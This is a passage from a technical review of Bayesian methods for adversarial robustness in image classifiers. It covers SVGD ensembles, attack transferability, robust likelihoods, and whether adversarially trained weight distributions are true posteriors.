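The SVGD results are more promising, but they lack a comparison with an ordinary ensemble that uses the same compute. Without the kernel, the SVGD update trains $n$ separate networks, and averaging their predictions gives a deep ensemble. Doan and colleagues compare their method with one adversarially trained network and with Adv-BNN, neither of which trains $n$ networks. Their gain could come from having more networks, the repulsion, the information-gain penalty or the unreliable attack. Training the same number of networks against attacks on their average, without the repulsion or the penalty, would separate the effect of having more networks from the other effects. The comparison also needs a single larger network with the same total compute, since the leaderboard's best networks are far bigger than the VGG-16 used here.

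Averaging could still help, because adversarially trained networks seem to share fewer weaknesses than ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy loss from a direct attack remained when they computed the attack on a different network. About 85% remained between an ordinary network and a Bayesian network, both trained on clean images, compared with 50% to 60% between a single adversarially trained network and Adv-BNN. These figures are approximate because they use the weaker attack with one draw per step.

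### Is the result still a posterior?

Feng and colleagues argue that none of these methods performs Bayesian inference. Variational inference approximates the posterior for a fixed set of training data. Adv-BNN and the SVGD method change the images during training to attack the current networks, so the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. They make the same objection to the certified method because it changes the likelihood.

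Wicker and colleagues' robust likelihood takes the minimum probability for each label separately, so its values across all labels can add up to less than 1, as the probabilities of a complete set of labels cannot. For example, if a network chooses between labels A and B, and its probability for A ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 over the ball around an image, the minimum is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, which add up to 0.7. Wicker and colleagues regard the likelihood as a well-defined probability, which would make Bayes' rule apply as usual. Multiplying it by the prior does still give a distribution over weights, but not the posterior of any model that predicts one of the two labels.

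One answer is to drop the requirement. Generalised Bayesian inference lets any loss take the place of the negative log-likelihood, which for adversarial training gives

$$q(w) \propto p(w)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i,\,w)\Big)$$

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) calls such a distribution an adversarially robust posterior and proves bounds on how well it performs on new data, though only for linear regression. Certified training fits this form because it computes the worst case separately for each setting of the weights. Adv-BNN does not, because its attacker targets the average over $q$, so one network's loss depends on all the others.

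Another approach is to include the attacker in the model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* gives the altered image a probability distribution that depends on the original image and the weights, then averages the likelihood over that distribution. The method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the attacker always makes one particular change, the prior is flat, and a single best setting of the weights replaces the posterior. *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) also puts a distribution on the attacked data. Wicker and colleagues object that averaging over possible attacks does not protect against the worst one. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) also averages over attacks instead of using the worst one, but "Bayesian" there describes the attacker, not the network.

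What the distribution is called doesn't affect measurements of robust accuracy, but it matters for the theory. The cancellation theorem concerns a posterior fitted to data on the manifold, while adversarial training adds images off the manifold. Even a confirmed gain for these methods would therefore not be evidence for the theorem.

It also matters for uncertainty, because disagreement between networks drawn from an altered distribution may not reflect what the original data leave undetermined. Feng and colleagues criticize this line of work for testing only accuracy. Wicker and colleagues did compare uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar images, and found that certified training usually made the networks less sure about the unfamiliar ones. However, they measured the average entropy of the individual networks, which leaves out the disagreement between them.
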